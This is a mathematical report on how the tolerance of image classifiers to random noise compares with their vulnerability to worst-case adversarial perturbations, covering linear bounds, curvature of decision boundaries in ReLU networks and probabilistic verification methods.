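F = d^(1/p)·‖w‖q/‖w‖2.

For every ε below some fixed threshold, the theorem states that

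C√ε·F ≤ rε/δp ≤ F/√(c − √(c′ε)),

where C, c and c′ are constants that do not depend on p, d, the weights or the point. The ratio is therefore of order F once ε is fixed. Since σ is of order d^(−1/p), this agrees with the normal approximation, but the theorem needs no assumption that the weight is well spread.

The proof uses only the second and fourth moments of w·v. It is easiest to follow in terms of zε, the standardised margin at the tolerated radius, because the ratio of tolerated random noise to worst-case noise is exactly ‖w‖q/(σ‖w‖2·zε). An upper bound on zε therefore gives a lower bound on the tolerated random noise, and vice versa.

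For the lower limit on the noise, recall that P is half the probability that |w·v| ≥ m/r. By Markov's inequality a non-negative variable reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Applied to (w·v)², whose mean is the variance, this gives

P ≤ 1/(2z²).

At the tolerated radius P equals ε, and so zε ≤ 1/√(2ε).

The other side needs a guarantee that flips do happen. Markov's inequality can't supply one, but the Paley–Zygmund inequality can. For a non-negative variable X and a fraction θ between 0 and 1,

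Pr(X > θ·E(X)) ≥ (1 − θ)²·E(X)²/E(X²).

With X = (w·v)² and θ = z², the last factor is 1/K, where K is the average fourth power of w·v divided by its squared variance. Hence, for z below 1,

P ≥ (1 − z²)²/(2K),

and zε ≥ √(1 − √(2Kε)) as long as 2Kε is below 1. A variable that was almost always zero and occasionally huge would have an enormous K, and the guarantee would be worthless. Noise from an ℓp ball can't behave like that. Barthe and colleagues had shown that its moments stay within constant multiples of the expected size.

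Franceschi and colleagues leave those multiples as unspecified constants C, c and c′, so the theorem gives the order of the ratio but no numbers. For the three main balls, we can calculate the constants from the exact variance and the kurtosis formulas given earlier. K is at most 3 for the cube and the round ball and at most 6 for the octahedron. At ε = 1.5 per cent, zε lies between 0.84 and 5.77 for the cube and the round ball, and between 0.76 and 5.77 for the octahedron. The normal value is 2.17. The bounds on the tolerated radius differ by a factor of about seven, with the true value somewhere in the middle.

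The lower bound is much looser when flips are rare. At ε = 10^(−6), Markov's inequality allows zε to be as large as 707, while the normal value is 4.75. Franceschi and colleagues therefore prove a second lower bound for p above 1, in which a constant divided by √(ln(3/ε)) replaces C√ε. They apply Markov's inequality to exp(s·w·v) instead of (w·v)², much as in the proof of the bound exp(−z²/2) for the cube. The cube bound limits zε to 5.26 at ε = 10^(−6), close to the normal value. Their constant shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. This is expected, because a single large coordinate makes extreme sums more common in the octahedron.

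The paper's extension to more than two classes is less satisfying. A classifier with L classes assigns the label with the largest of L linear scores, and noise flips the label if any of the other L − 1 scores exceeds it. Bounding the probability of a flip by the sum of these L − 1 probabilities means replacing ε with ε/(L − 1) in the lower bound, which divides C√ε by about 32 when there are 1,000 classes. Most of this loss comes from Markov's inequality. If the normal approximation holds that far into the tail, the same replacement raises zε only from 2.17 to 4.17, which roughly halves the guaranteed radius. In the paper's experiments, the lower bound still held with ε unchanged.

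### How the weights change the ratio

For the round ball, F is always √d. For the cube, it is ‖w‖1/‖w‖2, which ranges from 1 for a single nonzero weight to √d for equal weights. For the octahedron, it is d·‖w‖∞/‖w‖2, which is smallest for equal weights (√d) and largest for a single nonzero weight (d).

Proposition 1 of Franceschi and colleagues gives the typical value. If the direction of w is random, then for p above 1, as d grows,

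F/√d → √2·(Γ((2p − 1)/(2p − 2))/√π)^(1−1/p).

We can treat such weights as independent normal draws. By the law of large numbers, ‖w‖q is then close to a constant times d^(1/q), and ‖w‖2 is close to a constant times √d. Because 1/p + 1/q = 1, the powers of d combine to √d, with a coefficient that tends to 1 for p = 2 and to √(2/π), or about 0.80, for p = ∞.

For p = 1 the dual norm is the largest weight, and the law of large numbers does not apply to a maximum. The largest of d normal draws grows like √(2 ln d) standard deviations, so F is close to √(2d ln d). Convergence is slow, and at d = 3,072 this expression is still about 7 per cent too high.

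The next table gives rε/δp for d = 3,072 and ε = 1.5 per cent. The figures are calculated from the formulas for P, not taken from published results. The calculation is exact for the round ball and for a single weight, and uses the normal approximation elsewhere.

| Ball | One nonzero weight | Weights like normal draws | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1.03 | 35 | 44 |
| ℓ2 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
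| ℓ1 | 877 | about 68 | 18 |

The entry 1.03 is the clearest exception to the √d gap. With w = (1, 0, …, 0) and noise from the cube, only the first coordinate matters, so the flip probability is (1 − δ∞/r)/2. Solving for the radius gives

rε = δ∞/(1 − 2ε),

which is about 1.03δ∞ at ε = 1.5 per cent. Random noise is then practically as dangerous as an adversary, in any number of dimensions. (Franceschi and colleagues state that the two radii are equal here, which is exact only as ε goes to zero.) The normal approximation, which is unreliable for a single weight, would give an impossible ratio of 0.80.

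It would be a mistake to read the table as showing that classifiers with equal weights handle ℓ∞ noise best. When the normal approximation holds,

rε ≈ δ2/(σ·Φ⁻¹(1−ε)),

for every p. The tolerated radius depends on the weights only through the ordinary Euclidean distance to the boundary. Two classifiers with the same Euclidean distance tolerate about the same random noise, even if one spreads its weight more evenly than the other. What changes is the adversary's budget: an ℓ∞ adversary needs less against evenly spread weights, and the ratio goes up because its denominator went down.

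### The test on handwritten digits

Franceschi and colleagues tested their result on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, which it did with 84 per cent accuracy on the test set. For 1,000 test images and a range of values of p, they searched for the smallest radius at which 1.5 per cent of uniform draws from the ball were misclassified. They compared the results with the estimate

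rε ≈ 0.72·√d·(Γ((2p − 1)/(2p − 2))/√π)^(1−1/p)·δp.

This is Proposition 1 with one fitted constant, 0.72. It uses the typical value of F for random weights instead of the classifier's own weights, so it requires only p, d and the distance to the boundary. The paper describes the agreement as remarkably accurate for all tested values of p.

However, a single constant can't be quite right for every p. The limit in Proposition 1 contains a factor √2 that the estimate lacks, so the fit amounts to rε/δp = (0.72/√2)·F ≈ 0.51·F. The normal approximation gives F a coefficient of 1/(σd^(1/p)·2.17), which changes with p. This comparison was calculated for this report and is not in the paper.

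| Ball | Coefficient of F, normal approximation | Coefficient of F, fitted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| ℓ2 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ℓ1 | 0.33 | not defined (the formula diverges as p approaches 1) |

For p = 2, the exact formula doesn't depend on the weights, and it shows that the estimate is 10 per cent too high for any linear classifier on 784 pixels. For p = ∞, the estimate would be 36 per cent too low if the weights looked random. I suspect they didn't, because many pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always black, and a classifier with little weight on them has a smaller ‖w‖1 than random weights would have. Replacing the true F with its random-weight value would then raise the estimate and cancel part of the error in the constant.

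A linear classifier needs no fitted constant, because its weights are known and σ has a closed form. The value 0.72 is also specific to a tolerated flip rate of ε = 1.5 per cent. For ε = 0.1 per cent, the same estimate would need a constant of about 0.51.

### Gaussian noise

Sensor noise is often closer to Gaussian than to uniform, and it may be stronger in some coordinates or correlated between them. Let the noise be r·g, where g is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Franceschi and colleagues scale Σ so that its diagonal entries sum to 1, which makes r the root-mean-square length of the noise.

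Here no approximation is necessary. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal, and w·g has standard deviation ‖√Σw‖2, where √Σ is the symmetric square root of Σ. The flip probability is therefore

P = Q(m/(r‖√Σw‖2)).

Setting P = ε, solving for r and dividing by δ2 = m/‖w‖2 gives

rε/δ2 = ‖w‖2/(‖√Σw‖2·Φ⁻¹(1−ε)).

The formula is exact in every dimension for any ε between zero and one half, provided the noise changes the weighted sum. Theorem 2 of the 2018 paper has the same first factor, ‖w‖2/‖√Σw‖2, but only bounds the remaining factor, between 1/√(2 ln(1/ε)) and 1/√(1 − √(3ε)) for ε below 1/3.

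| Tolerated flip rate ε | Lower bound | Exact, 1/Φ⁻¹(1−ε) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.74 |
| 1.5% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.13 |
| 0.1% | 0.27 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 0.0001% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The lower bound comes from the exponential argument and follows the exact value closely. The upper bound comes from Paley–Zygmund and never drops below 1, however rare the flips. (The published proof of the upper bound understates the fourth moment of a normal variable. With the correct value the argument gives √(6ε) in place of √(3ε), but the bound as stated is still true, as one can check against the exact formula.)

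For white noise, in which every coordinate is independent and has variance 1/d, the ratio is √d/Φ⁻¹(1−ε), practically the same as for the round ball. For other noise, the ratio depends on how much of the noise points along w. The square of ‖√Σw‖2/‖w‖2 is a weighted average of the variances of the noise in its principal directions, and each weight is the share of ‖w‖2² in that direction. If w has no special relation to the noise, this average is about 1/d and the ratio is still proportional to √d. If the noise affects only a tenth of the pixels, all equally, and these pixels carry 40 per cent of the squared weight, the ratio is half as large as for white noise. If all the noise lies along w, the ratio is 1/Φ⁻¹(1−ε), or 0.46 at ε = 1.5 per cent, and does not depend on d. The ratio can fall below 1 because Gaussian noise is unbounded and is sometimes much larger than its typical length.

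### Noise that is partly chosen

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, use the term semi-random noise for a case between random and worst-case noise. The attacker is restricted to a randomly chosen k-dimensional subspace and picks the shortest perturbation in it that changes the label.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the attacker's best direction within the subspace is wS, the projection of w onto it. The attacker needs a perturbation of length m/‖wS‖2, which is ‖w‖2/‖wS‖2 times the distance to the boundary. A random subspace of k dimensions captures on average a fraction k/d of the squared length of w, so this ratio is about √(d/k). It is 1 when k = d and of order √d when k = 1.

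Their first theorem proves this for any number of classes, with constants that do not depend on d. For k ≥ 250, at the confidence level they plot, the squared ratio is between 0.8 and 1.3 times d/k. For a single random direction, the same formulas give a much wider range for the ratio, from 0.31√d to 33√d. Some of this width is unavoidable because a random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary.

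Because of the square root, an attacker who can optimise within one per cent of the dimensions needs only ten times the worst-case length, whatever d is. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, d is 150,528. An attacker who can optimise within 1,505 random directions then succeeds at ten times the distance to the boundary, while one who can only draw uniform noise of that length would need about 10^330 draws, by the exact formula for the ℓ2 ball.

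### Accuracy under the two standards

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) argues for requiring that few perturbations within the radius flip the label, rather than none. It counts a point as an error only if more than a share ε of the noise around it leads to a wrong label. With ε = 0, this is essentially the worst-case standard.

The two standards can be compared in a model with two classes, whose points are normally distributed with identity covariance around the means μ and −μ. The noise is uniform in an ℓ2 ball whose radius r is less than ‖μ‖2. Under the worst-case standard, a correctly classified point counts as an error if it lies within r of the boundary. Under the probabilistic standard, it counts only if more than a share ε of the noise ball's volume lies across the boundary, which happens when the point is within about r·Φ⁻¹(1−ε)/√d of the boundary.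 This distance shrinks as the dimension d grows, so for any fixed positive ε, the best error rate under the probabilistic standard approaches the ordinary error rate at a rate of 1/√d. At ε = 0, which is the worst-case standard, the gap between the two error rates remains.

Suppose the classes are equally common, ‖μ‖2 = 2, r = 1 and d = 3,072. The best classifier is wrong on 2.3 per cent of points. If we tolerate a flip rate of 1 per cent, the error rises to 2.5 per cent, and if we tolerate none it rises to 15.9 per cent. (The model and the limit are theirs, the numbers are not.)

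I find this result less reassuring than it first looks. When the classes are equally common, the paper's formula gives the same classifier, the sign of x·μ, for every ε. This classifier passes the probabilistic test because the test is easier, and an attacker still needs the same perturbation as before. The paper's experiments with neural networks also show a gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to attack. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the paper's method classified 88.55 per cent of test images correctly under the probabilistic standard with ε = 1 per cent, but only 0.71 per cent against an attack within the same ℓ∞ radius.

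### What a low flip rate shows about attacks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, regard the combination of tolerance to random noise and vulnerability to worst-case noise as a danger. They start from the earlier bound for ℓ2 noise, ½(1 − h²)^(d/2) with h = δ2/r. If h stays fixed, the number of random draws needed to see one flip grows exponentially with d.

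They then build a model in which a linear classifier does very well on every ordinary test. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each at a small distance s from it. The balls overlap almost entirely. In high dimension d, though, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to the slice through its centre parallel to the boundary, so nearly every point lies on the correct side, at a distance of about s from the boundary. Their theorems bound the probabilities of an error, a successful attack and a random flip. For s = 0.05, d = 10,000 and points spread uniformly over each ball, the bounds give the following.

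- The classifier mislabels fewer than two points in a million.
- An attack of length 0.1 succeeds on all but two points in a million.
- Random noise from a ball of radius 0.1 gives a wrong label less than once in 30,000 tries.

An attacker can reuse a perturbation instead of computing a new one for each point. Any perturbation that pushes one point more than a small distance past the boundary will, with high probability, also flip the prediction for another point of the same class.

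Random noise becomes harmless as d grows only if its Euclidean radius stays fixed and the distance to the boundary does not shrink. Sutton and colleagues warn that noise of a fixed ℓ∞ radius behaves differently. For the cube, z is about √3·δ2/r, which does not depend on d, so constant noise per pixel does not become harmless just because an image has more pixels. Sutton and colleagues construct a second model in which the typical distance to the boundary goes to zero, and there random noise keeps flipping labels at a steady rate in every dimension.

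In the image tests, random noise was less effective than worst-case noise, as the theory predicts, but it flipped far more predictions than the theory allows for a linear classifier. In two-class problems from CIFAR-10, an attack succeeded on about 90 per cent of test images. Each of these images then received 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from a ball with ten times the radius of the successful attack. At least one perturbation flipped the prediction for about 41 per cent of the images. For a linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions, the share would be roughly one image in 35,000. Either the attacks were not the shortest possible, or the networks are far from linear over such distances, or both.

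From the exponential bound Sutton and colleagues conclude that random perturbations are an inefficient way to detect vulnerability to attacks. For noise of about the same length as the attack, that is plainly true. But for a linear classifier the remedy is to use more noise. Raise the ℓ2 radius until the flip rate is easy to measure, say 1.5 per cent, and the formula for rε gives the distance to the boundary. With d = 3,072 it is the radius divided by 26. A few thousand draws are enough, and nobody has to know the weights. (Randomised smoothing builds on a related idea for classifiers that need not be linear.)

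For balls other than ℓ2, we can infer much less from the flip rate unless we know how the classifier's weight is spread across coordinates. If noise from the cube of radius r flips 1.5 per cent of labels, the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary could be r/1.03, but it could also be r/44. So a low flip rate alone doesn't show whether a classifier is safe from attack. We also need to know the noise radius, the dimension and, except for ℓ2 noise, the weights.

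### Which standard to use

The worst case is the right standard when someone may choose the perturbation, and the flip rate is the right standard when the perturbation is random noise. In some tasks, no accurate linear classifier can meet a demanding worst-case standard. Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015 that, for two equally common classes and a boundary through the origin, the average distance to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class means, plus a term proportional to the error rate. If the means are close together, every accurate linear classifier is therefore easy to attack, though it may still tolerate a great deal of random noise.

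The difficulty is knowing whether the disturbance really is noise without a preferred direction. The same paper gives the example of a linear classifier that tells images with one vertical line from images with one horizontal line. The vertical images are slightly brighter overall, so the classifier can reach perfect accuracy by adding up all the pixels. With 2,500 pixels and the brightness difference used in the paper, it tolerates random noise at least 15 times as long as the worst-case perturbation at a flip rate of 1 per cent. But the worst-case perturbation is a uniform change in brightness of only 0.002 per pixel, which a passing cloud could cause, while the line itself stands out by 1. Flip rates under uniform or white noise would not reveal this weakness. The covariance formula for Gaussian noise would, if the designer included changes of lighting in Σ.

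## When the result holds for nonlinear models

The result for the linear flip probability holds almost unchanged when a linear classifier has more than two classes. For a neural network, whether it holds depends on how flat the decision boundary is across the whole noise ball. Curvature that is hard to see in a plot can raise the flip probability from 0.3 per cent to above 99 per cent.

### Several linear classes

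Let fk(x) = wk·x + bk be the score of class k, and let c be the label of x, the class with the highest score. For any rival class k, the difference fc − fk is again a linear function, with weights wc − wk, so all the earlier formulas apply to it. Let Pk be the probability that noise lifts the score of class k to that of class c or above. Each rival has its own half-space in which this happens, and the label flips in the union of these half-spaces. Therefore

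largest Pk ≤ P ≤ sum of all the Pk.

Suppose three rival classes have standardised margins of 2.2, 2.5 and 3. By the normal approximation, their probabilities of outscoring class c are 1.39, 0.62 and 0.13 per cent, so P lies between 1.4 and 2.1 per cent. When flips are rare, P is usually close to the sum, because noise that makes two rival classes both outscore class c is much rarer. The exception is when two rival classes have weight differences that point in almost the same direction.

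The rival that an attacker can reach with the smallest perturbation need not be the one that random noise is most likely to reach. Suppose the noise is drawn from the cube with r = 3 and d = 3,072. Rival A differs from class c in the weight of a single pixel and is at an ℓ∞ distance of 2. Rival B differs from c in every weight, by amounts that look like normal draws, and is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. An attacker can reach B with a perturbation a twentieth as large as A requires. But the noise reaches A with probability 17 per cent and B with probability 0.5 per cent, because A's Euclidean distance is 2 and B's is 4.4.

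With more than two classes, P can exceed one half. If three classes meet at equal angles at a point in the plane, noise around a point very close to the junction flips the label almost two thirds of the time. P still never falls as r grows. The region with label c is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, so a straight path that leaves it cannot re-enter.

With a nonlinear classifier, P may not even increase steadily with the noise radius. If a rival class occupies only a small region near x, larger noise mostly lands beyond that region and P falls again. The smallest radius at which P reaches ε can then be far from the largest radius at which P is at most ε, so "tolerated radius" has to be defined as one or the other.

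### One linear region of a ReLU network

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes u, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs u if it is positive and zero otherwise. The input space splits into convex regions in which no u changes sign, and the network is linear in each region. If the entire noise ball lies in one region, the linear formulas are exact, with the gradient of f at x in place of w.

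Inside the region that contains x, each u is a linear function of the input, so by the distance formula its switching point is at an ℓp distance of |u(x)|/‖∇u(x)‖q from x. The ball lies in one region if r is no larger than the smallest of these distances.

At useful noise radii, some noise vector can almost always switch a first-layer unit. For the cube with 3,072 inputs and a unit whose weights look like normal draws, the largest change the noise can make to u is about 76.6 times the standard deviation of that change. Every such unit would have to be at least 76.6 standard deviations from its switching point for no noise vector to switch any of them. By comparison, at a flip rate of 1.5 per cent, the label is only 2.17 standard deviations from flipping.

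Ordinary draws also switch units. Suppose a layer has 1,024 units, the values of u are normally distributed around zero, and the noise moves each u by 1 per cent of their spread. Each unit then switches with probability arctan(0.01)/π, or about 0.3 per cent, so on average about three units switch per draw.

A unit's switch may have little effect, because a unit near zero contributes almost nothing to the next layer on either side of its switching point. The effects of many switches can also partly cancel. P depends only on where the boundary runs inside the ball, so the function may bend elsewhere in the ball as long as the boundary is close to a hyperplane.

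### Boundaries that are nearly flat

Franceschi and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let x* be the point of the boundary closest to x in the ℓp norm, and take the hyperplane tangent to the boundary at x*. Draw two planes parallel to it, one a fraction γ of the way back from x* to x, the other equally far beyond x*. The classifier is (γ, η)-locally approximately flat, or (γ, η)-LAF, at x if the following holds within the ℓp ball of radius η around x:

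- every point on x's side of the nearer plane has the same label as x,
- every point beyond the farther plane has a different label.

Between the two planes the boundary can do anything. A linear classifier satisfies the definition with γ = 0 and η = ∞.

The limits on P follow directly. The ball of radius δp around x touches the boundary at x*, so the tangent hyperplane touches that ball too and is at an ℓp distance of exactly δp from x. The parallel planes are therefore at distances (1 − γ)δp and (1 + γ)δp. If r is at most η, noise that stops short of the nearer plane cannot flip the label, and noise that crosses the farther plane must. Write Plin(δ) for the flip probability of a linear classifier at distance δ whose weights are g, the gradient of f at x*. Then

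Plin((1 + γ)δp) ≤ P ≤ Plin((1 − γ)δp).

When the normal approximation holds, the limits on P are Q((1 + γ)z) and Q((1 − γ)z). If the linear formula gives 1.5 per cent and γ is 0.1, then z = 2.17 and P lies between 0.85 and 2.5 per cent. For rarer flips, the same γ gives a much wider range relative to the linear value. If the linear formula gives 0.006 per cent, P lies between about 0.0012 and 0.027 per cent, so the upper limit is more than 20 times the lower.

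The effect on the tolerated radius is simpler. It lies within a factor of 1 − γ to 1 + γ of the linear value, whatever ε is. Theorem 3 of the 2018 paper states this in terms of the constants from the linear case. With F now computed from g instead of w,

(1 − γ)·C√ε·F ≤ rε/δp ≤ (1 + γ)·F/√(c − √(c′ε)),

provided that η is at least δp times the right-hand side.

This condition is demanding and only loosely local, because the boundary has to stay between the two planes out to at least the tolerated radius. In the examples with 3,072 inputs, that radius at ε = 1.5 per cent was 26 times the distance to the boundary for the round ball and 35 times for the cube.

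Franceschi and colleagues relax the condition in two ways that make it more realistic. First, they allow any hyperplane through x* to replace the tangent, since the boundaries of ReLU networks have kinks where no tangent exists. Second, their results still hold if the labels inside the ball are as required only with high probability. If a fraction β of the noise lands where the definition fails, the limits on P widen by at most β on each side. The estimate for random noise may therefore hold even if an attacker can find directions in which the boundary bends sharply.

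Gaussian noise always has some chance of landing outside the ball of radius η. Their Theorem 4 allows for this by using ε/2 in the lower limit and 3ε/2 in the upper one, and by requiring a somewhat larger η. For white noise in 3,072 dimensions at ε = 1.5 per cent, η needs to be only about 1.5 per cent larger.

### Small curvatures add up

At a distance s along the tangent plane from the point of contact, a sphere of radius R is about s²/(2R) away from the plane. Noise from the ℓ2 ball is almost entirely parallel to that plane, so s is close to r. If r = 26δ2, the radius of curvature must be at least 3,400δ2 to keep this gap below a tenth of δ2.

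The 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues proves a result of this kind for their semi-random noise, in which an attacker searches a random subspace of k dimensions. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely within one class, and use the smaller of the two sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. Their condition is

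κδ2 ≤ 0.2k/(ζd),

where ζ depends on k and on the confidence required, and is close to 1 once k is in the hundreds. Under this condition, the linear limits on the attacker's perturbation still hold after multiplying the lower one by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45.

The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes, excluding classes too far away to matter. These boundaries are considered separately because two of them can meet at a sharp edge, where the curvature is infinite even if the classifier is linear.

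For a single random direction (k = 1), the condition becomes extreme. At the confidence level they plot, ζ is then above 1,000. For an image with 150,528 values, the radius of curvature would have to be about 800 million times the distance to the boundary. This comes from guarding against the sharpest bend in any direction and the unluckiest choice of direction. The flip probability depends on something milder, as a second-order expansion shows:

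f(x + rv) ≈ f(x) + r(g·v) + ½r²(v·Hv).

Here g is the gradient at x and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The last term is a sum of products vivj, each multiplied by an entry of H. The coordinates of the noise are uncorrelated, so the products with i ≠ j average to zero, and each vi² averages to σ². The curvature therefore shifts the mean of f by

½r²σ²·tr(H),

where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the d diagonal entries. Each entry may be tiny, but if they mostly have the same sign, their sum need not be. The standard deviation of the linear term is rσ‖g‖2, so the shift changes the standardised margin by ½rσ·tr(H)/‖g‖2.

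A sphere shows how large the effect of curvature can be. Let one class fill a ball of radius 100δ2 in 3,072 dimensions, and put x inside it at distance δ2 from the surface. In a two-dimensional plot the surface looks nearly straight, since at 5δ2 to the side it is only δ2/8 from its tangent. For ℓ2 noise of radius 20δ2, the linear formula gives z = 2.77 and a flip probability of 0.3 per cent. But the noise is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre to x, so by Pythagoras it carries the point outwards by about 20²/(2 × 99), or 2.0 times δ2. That is twice the distance to the surface, so the true flip probability is above 99 per cent. If x is instead just outside the ball, at the same distance from the surface, the curvature lowers the flip probability to around 10^(−16).

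Curvatures of opposite sign cancel in the trace of H, as at a saddle. The curvature then only adds random variation, with a standard deviation of roughly r²σ²‖H‖F/√2, where ‖H‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of H. This variation barely affects P if its standard deviation is small compared with rσ‖g‖2.

A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. We therefore can't use the expansion to calculate the shift, but we can measure it directly. For a linear function, the average of f(x + rv) and f(x − rv) equals f(x). For any other function, the shift is the mean difference, over v, between that average and f(x).

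### The tests on VGG-19

Franceschi and colleagues tested the LAF prediction on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, using 200 ImageNet photographs. For a range of values of p, they searched for the radius at which 1.5 per cent of the noise draws changed the label. They compared this radius with the estimate they had fitted to the linear digit classifier, keeping its constant of 0.72. They report that the estimate accurately predicts the network's robustness for all the values of p they tried.

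The constant from a linear classifier of digits also fits a deep network, which is good evidence that the network's boundary is not badly curved over the noise ball for these images. The fit is weaker evidence about the exact flip rate, because the same constant is already 10 per cent too high for a linear classifier at p = 2, and errors of that size would hardly show when the radii vary so much with p. The distance δp was also only an estimate, since it came from an attack algorithm that finds a short perturbation but does not prove that none is shorter.

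They applied the estimate to quantisation as well. With rounding steps of size Δ and r = Δ/2, it becomes

Δ = (2 × 0.72/√π)·√d·δ∞.

An experiment compared the predicted number of bits with the number required for 8,000 images. The prediction was a good approximation, and most images kept their label with about 3 bits. For 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the formula gives an r of about 158 times δ∞. An image that only just keeps its label at 3 bits would then have a δ∞ of about 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so an attacker could change its label by moving every value by that amount. The experiment did not follow the noise model strictly, because the quantiser chose its levels to suit each image and added dithering, which scatters the rounding errors to make the picture look better.

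The last test, on 30,000 images, added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with variance proportional to the pixel's value. For a tolerated flip rate of 15 per cent, the theory predicts a ratio rε/δ2 between ½√d and 2√d if the gradient has a typical direction. Most ratios were roughly in this range, but some images with many white pixels exceeded the upper limit. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background and are therefore correlated with the network's boundary.

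The exact Gaussian formula supports this reading. For noise of equal strength on a set of pixels, a ratio above 2√d means that these pixels account for less than about a quarter of their proportional share of ‖g‖2². A network that largely ignores the background would behave this way, and its boundary could still be flat. In that case, the formula would give the right answer with the actual gradient and covariance.

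There is little direct evidence that the boundary is flat. Both papers show two-dimensional sections of the boundary, through an image and along a random direction, which look almost straight except where two classes meet. Fawzi and colleagues used pictures because κ is difficult to estimate in high dimension. The pictures are relevant because the curvature in a random direction is usually close to the average curvature, which is what shifts P. A section therefore shows the shift if it extends as far as the noise does.

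Fawzi and colleagues also measured how long a perturbation an attacker needs when confined to a random subspace. With one per cent of the dimensions available on VGG-19, the average length was 1.04 times the flat-boundary prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.08 over 1,000 images. Across their four combinations of network and dataset, the average differed from the prediction by at most 10 per cent. But these perturbations are only about ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, whereas uniform ℓ2 noise that flips 1.5 per cent of draws would be about 180 times that distance for an image of this size. The agreement may not hold for such long perturbations, since random noise in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier flipped far more images than a linear classifier would allow.

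VGG-19 dates from 2014, and there appears to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of γ, η or the average boundary curvature in vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) or other current architectures. Recent work measures how often noise flips these networks' predictions, or tries to prove limits on that rate, but doesn't test whether the boundary is flat.

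### Guaranteed limits from linear bounds

Nobody can verify the LAF condition for a large trained network, as Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, object. They replace the assumption with a computation. Existing verification methods can find two linear functions that satisfy

fL(x′) ≤ f(x′) ≤ fU(x′)

for every x′ in the noise ball, where f is the difference between the score of the current label and that of a rival. If f drops to zero, so does fL, and if fU drops to zero, so does f. With wL and wU for the weights of the two functions, this gives

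Pr(wU·v ≥ fU(x)/r) ≤ P ≤ Pr(wL·v ≥ fL(x)/r).

The lower and upper bounds are both flip probabilities of linear classifiers, so every formula and bound from the earlier sections applies to them. With several rival classes, the sum of their upper bounds is an upper bound on the total flip probability.

The linear functions come from replacing each ReLU with a pair of straight lines. Suppose a unit's sum u can take any value from −1 to 1 over the ball. Its output is then never below the line 0 (or the line u) or above the line (u + 1)/2. A unit whose sum keeps the same sign over the ball is already linear there, so it needs no replacement. Substituting the lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, gives fL and fU. These bounds can be loose because the lines don't match the ReLU exactly. In the example, the upper line is at 0.5 when u = 0, while the true output is 0. This gap grows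 with the noise radius and accumulates over the layers.

Weng and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the linear probability for noise from the cube. The table gives the average radii they certified for ten test images, using linear bounds from a method called CROWN.

| Network | No flip possible | P at most 0.01% | P at most 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
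| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

Allowing one flip in 10,000 draws raises the certified radius by 76 per cent for the shallowest network in the table and by 11 per cent for the deepest. At that flip rate, a linear classifier with 784 roughly normally distributed weights would tolerate about ten times its worst-case radius, so even the 76 per cent increase is small compared with what a flat boundary would give.

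The last two columns show that accepting flips in 95 per cent of draws instead of 0.01 per cent hardly increases the radius. The loss comes from the linear functions, which beyond a certain radius are so loose that fL is negative at x itself. No formula for the probability can help there, so replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the sharper bound exp(−z²/2) would gain little.

For Gaussian noise, the limits from Weng and colleagues are less reliable than they seem, because the linear functions are valid only inside the ball and the noise can fall outside it. They cap the standard deviation of each coordinate at a third of the radius, so that a single coordinate stays inside at least 99.7 per cent of the time. But with 784 independent coordinates at the cap, all of them stay inside only about 12 per cent of the time.

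Later methods reduce the slack by dividing the problem into cases. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) picks a unit that may switch and treats u ≥ 0 and u < 0 separately, because the unit is exactly linear in each case. It bounds the flip probability for each case, adds the results and keeps splitting until the total bounds are tight enough to give an answer. Once every unit has a fixed sign, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the method always reaches an answer for a ReLU network. However, it may take a long time, because the number of cases can double with every split.

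Wang and Tsiotras asked whether images keep their label with probability at least 95 per cent under small Gaussian noise, and gave each method 120 seconds per image. Their own version of PROVEN settled 67 per cent of the cases for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, but only 7 per cent with ten such layers. The better of their two splitting rules settled 100 per cent and 57 per cent, respectively. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers of 32 channels, PROVEN settled 3 per cent and the better rule 33 per cent. The splitting method's results are slightly less certain, because each case requires the probability that several linear inequalities hold together. Wang and Tsiotras estimated this by sampling, with a confidence above 99.99 per cent in nearly all problems.

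*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space itself into boxes and uses CROWN to prove that the outputs for a box are all acceptable or all unacceptable. The proven boxes give lower and upper bounds on the probability, and the gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes. The method always splits the undecided box with the highest probability next, using samples near the boundary to guide the cut.

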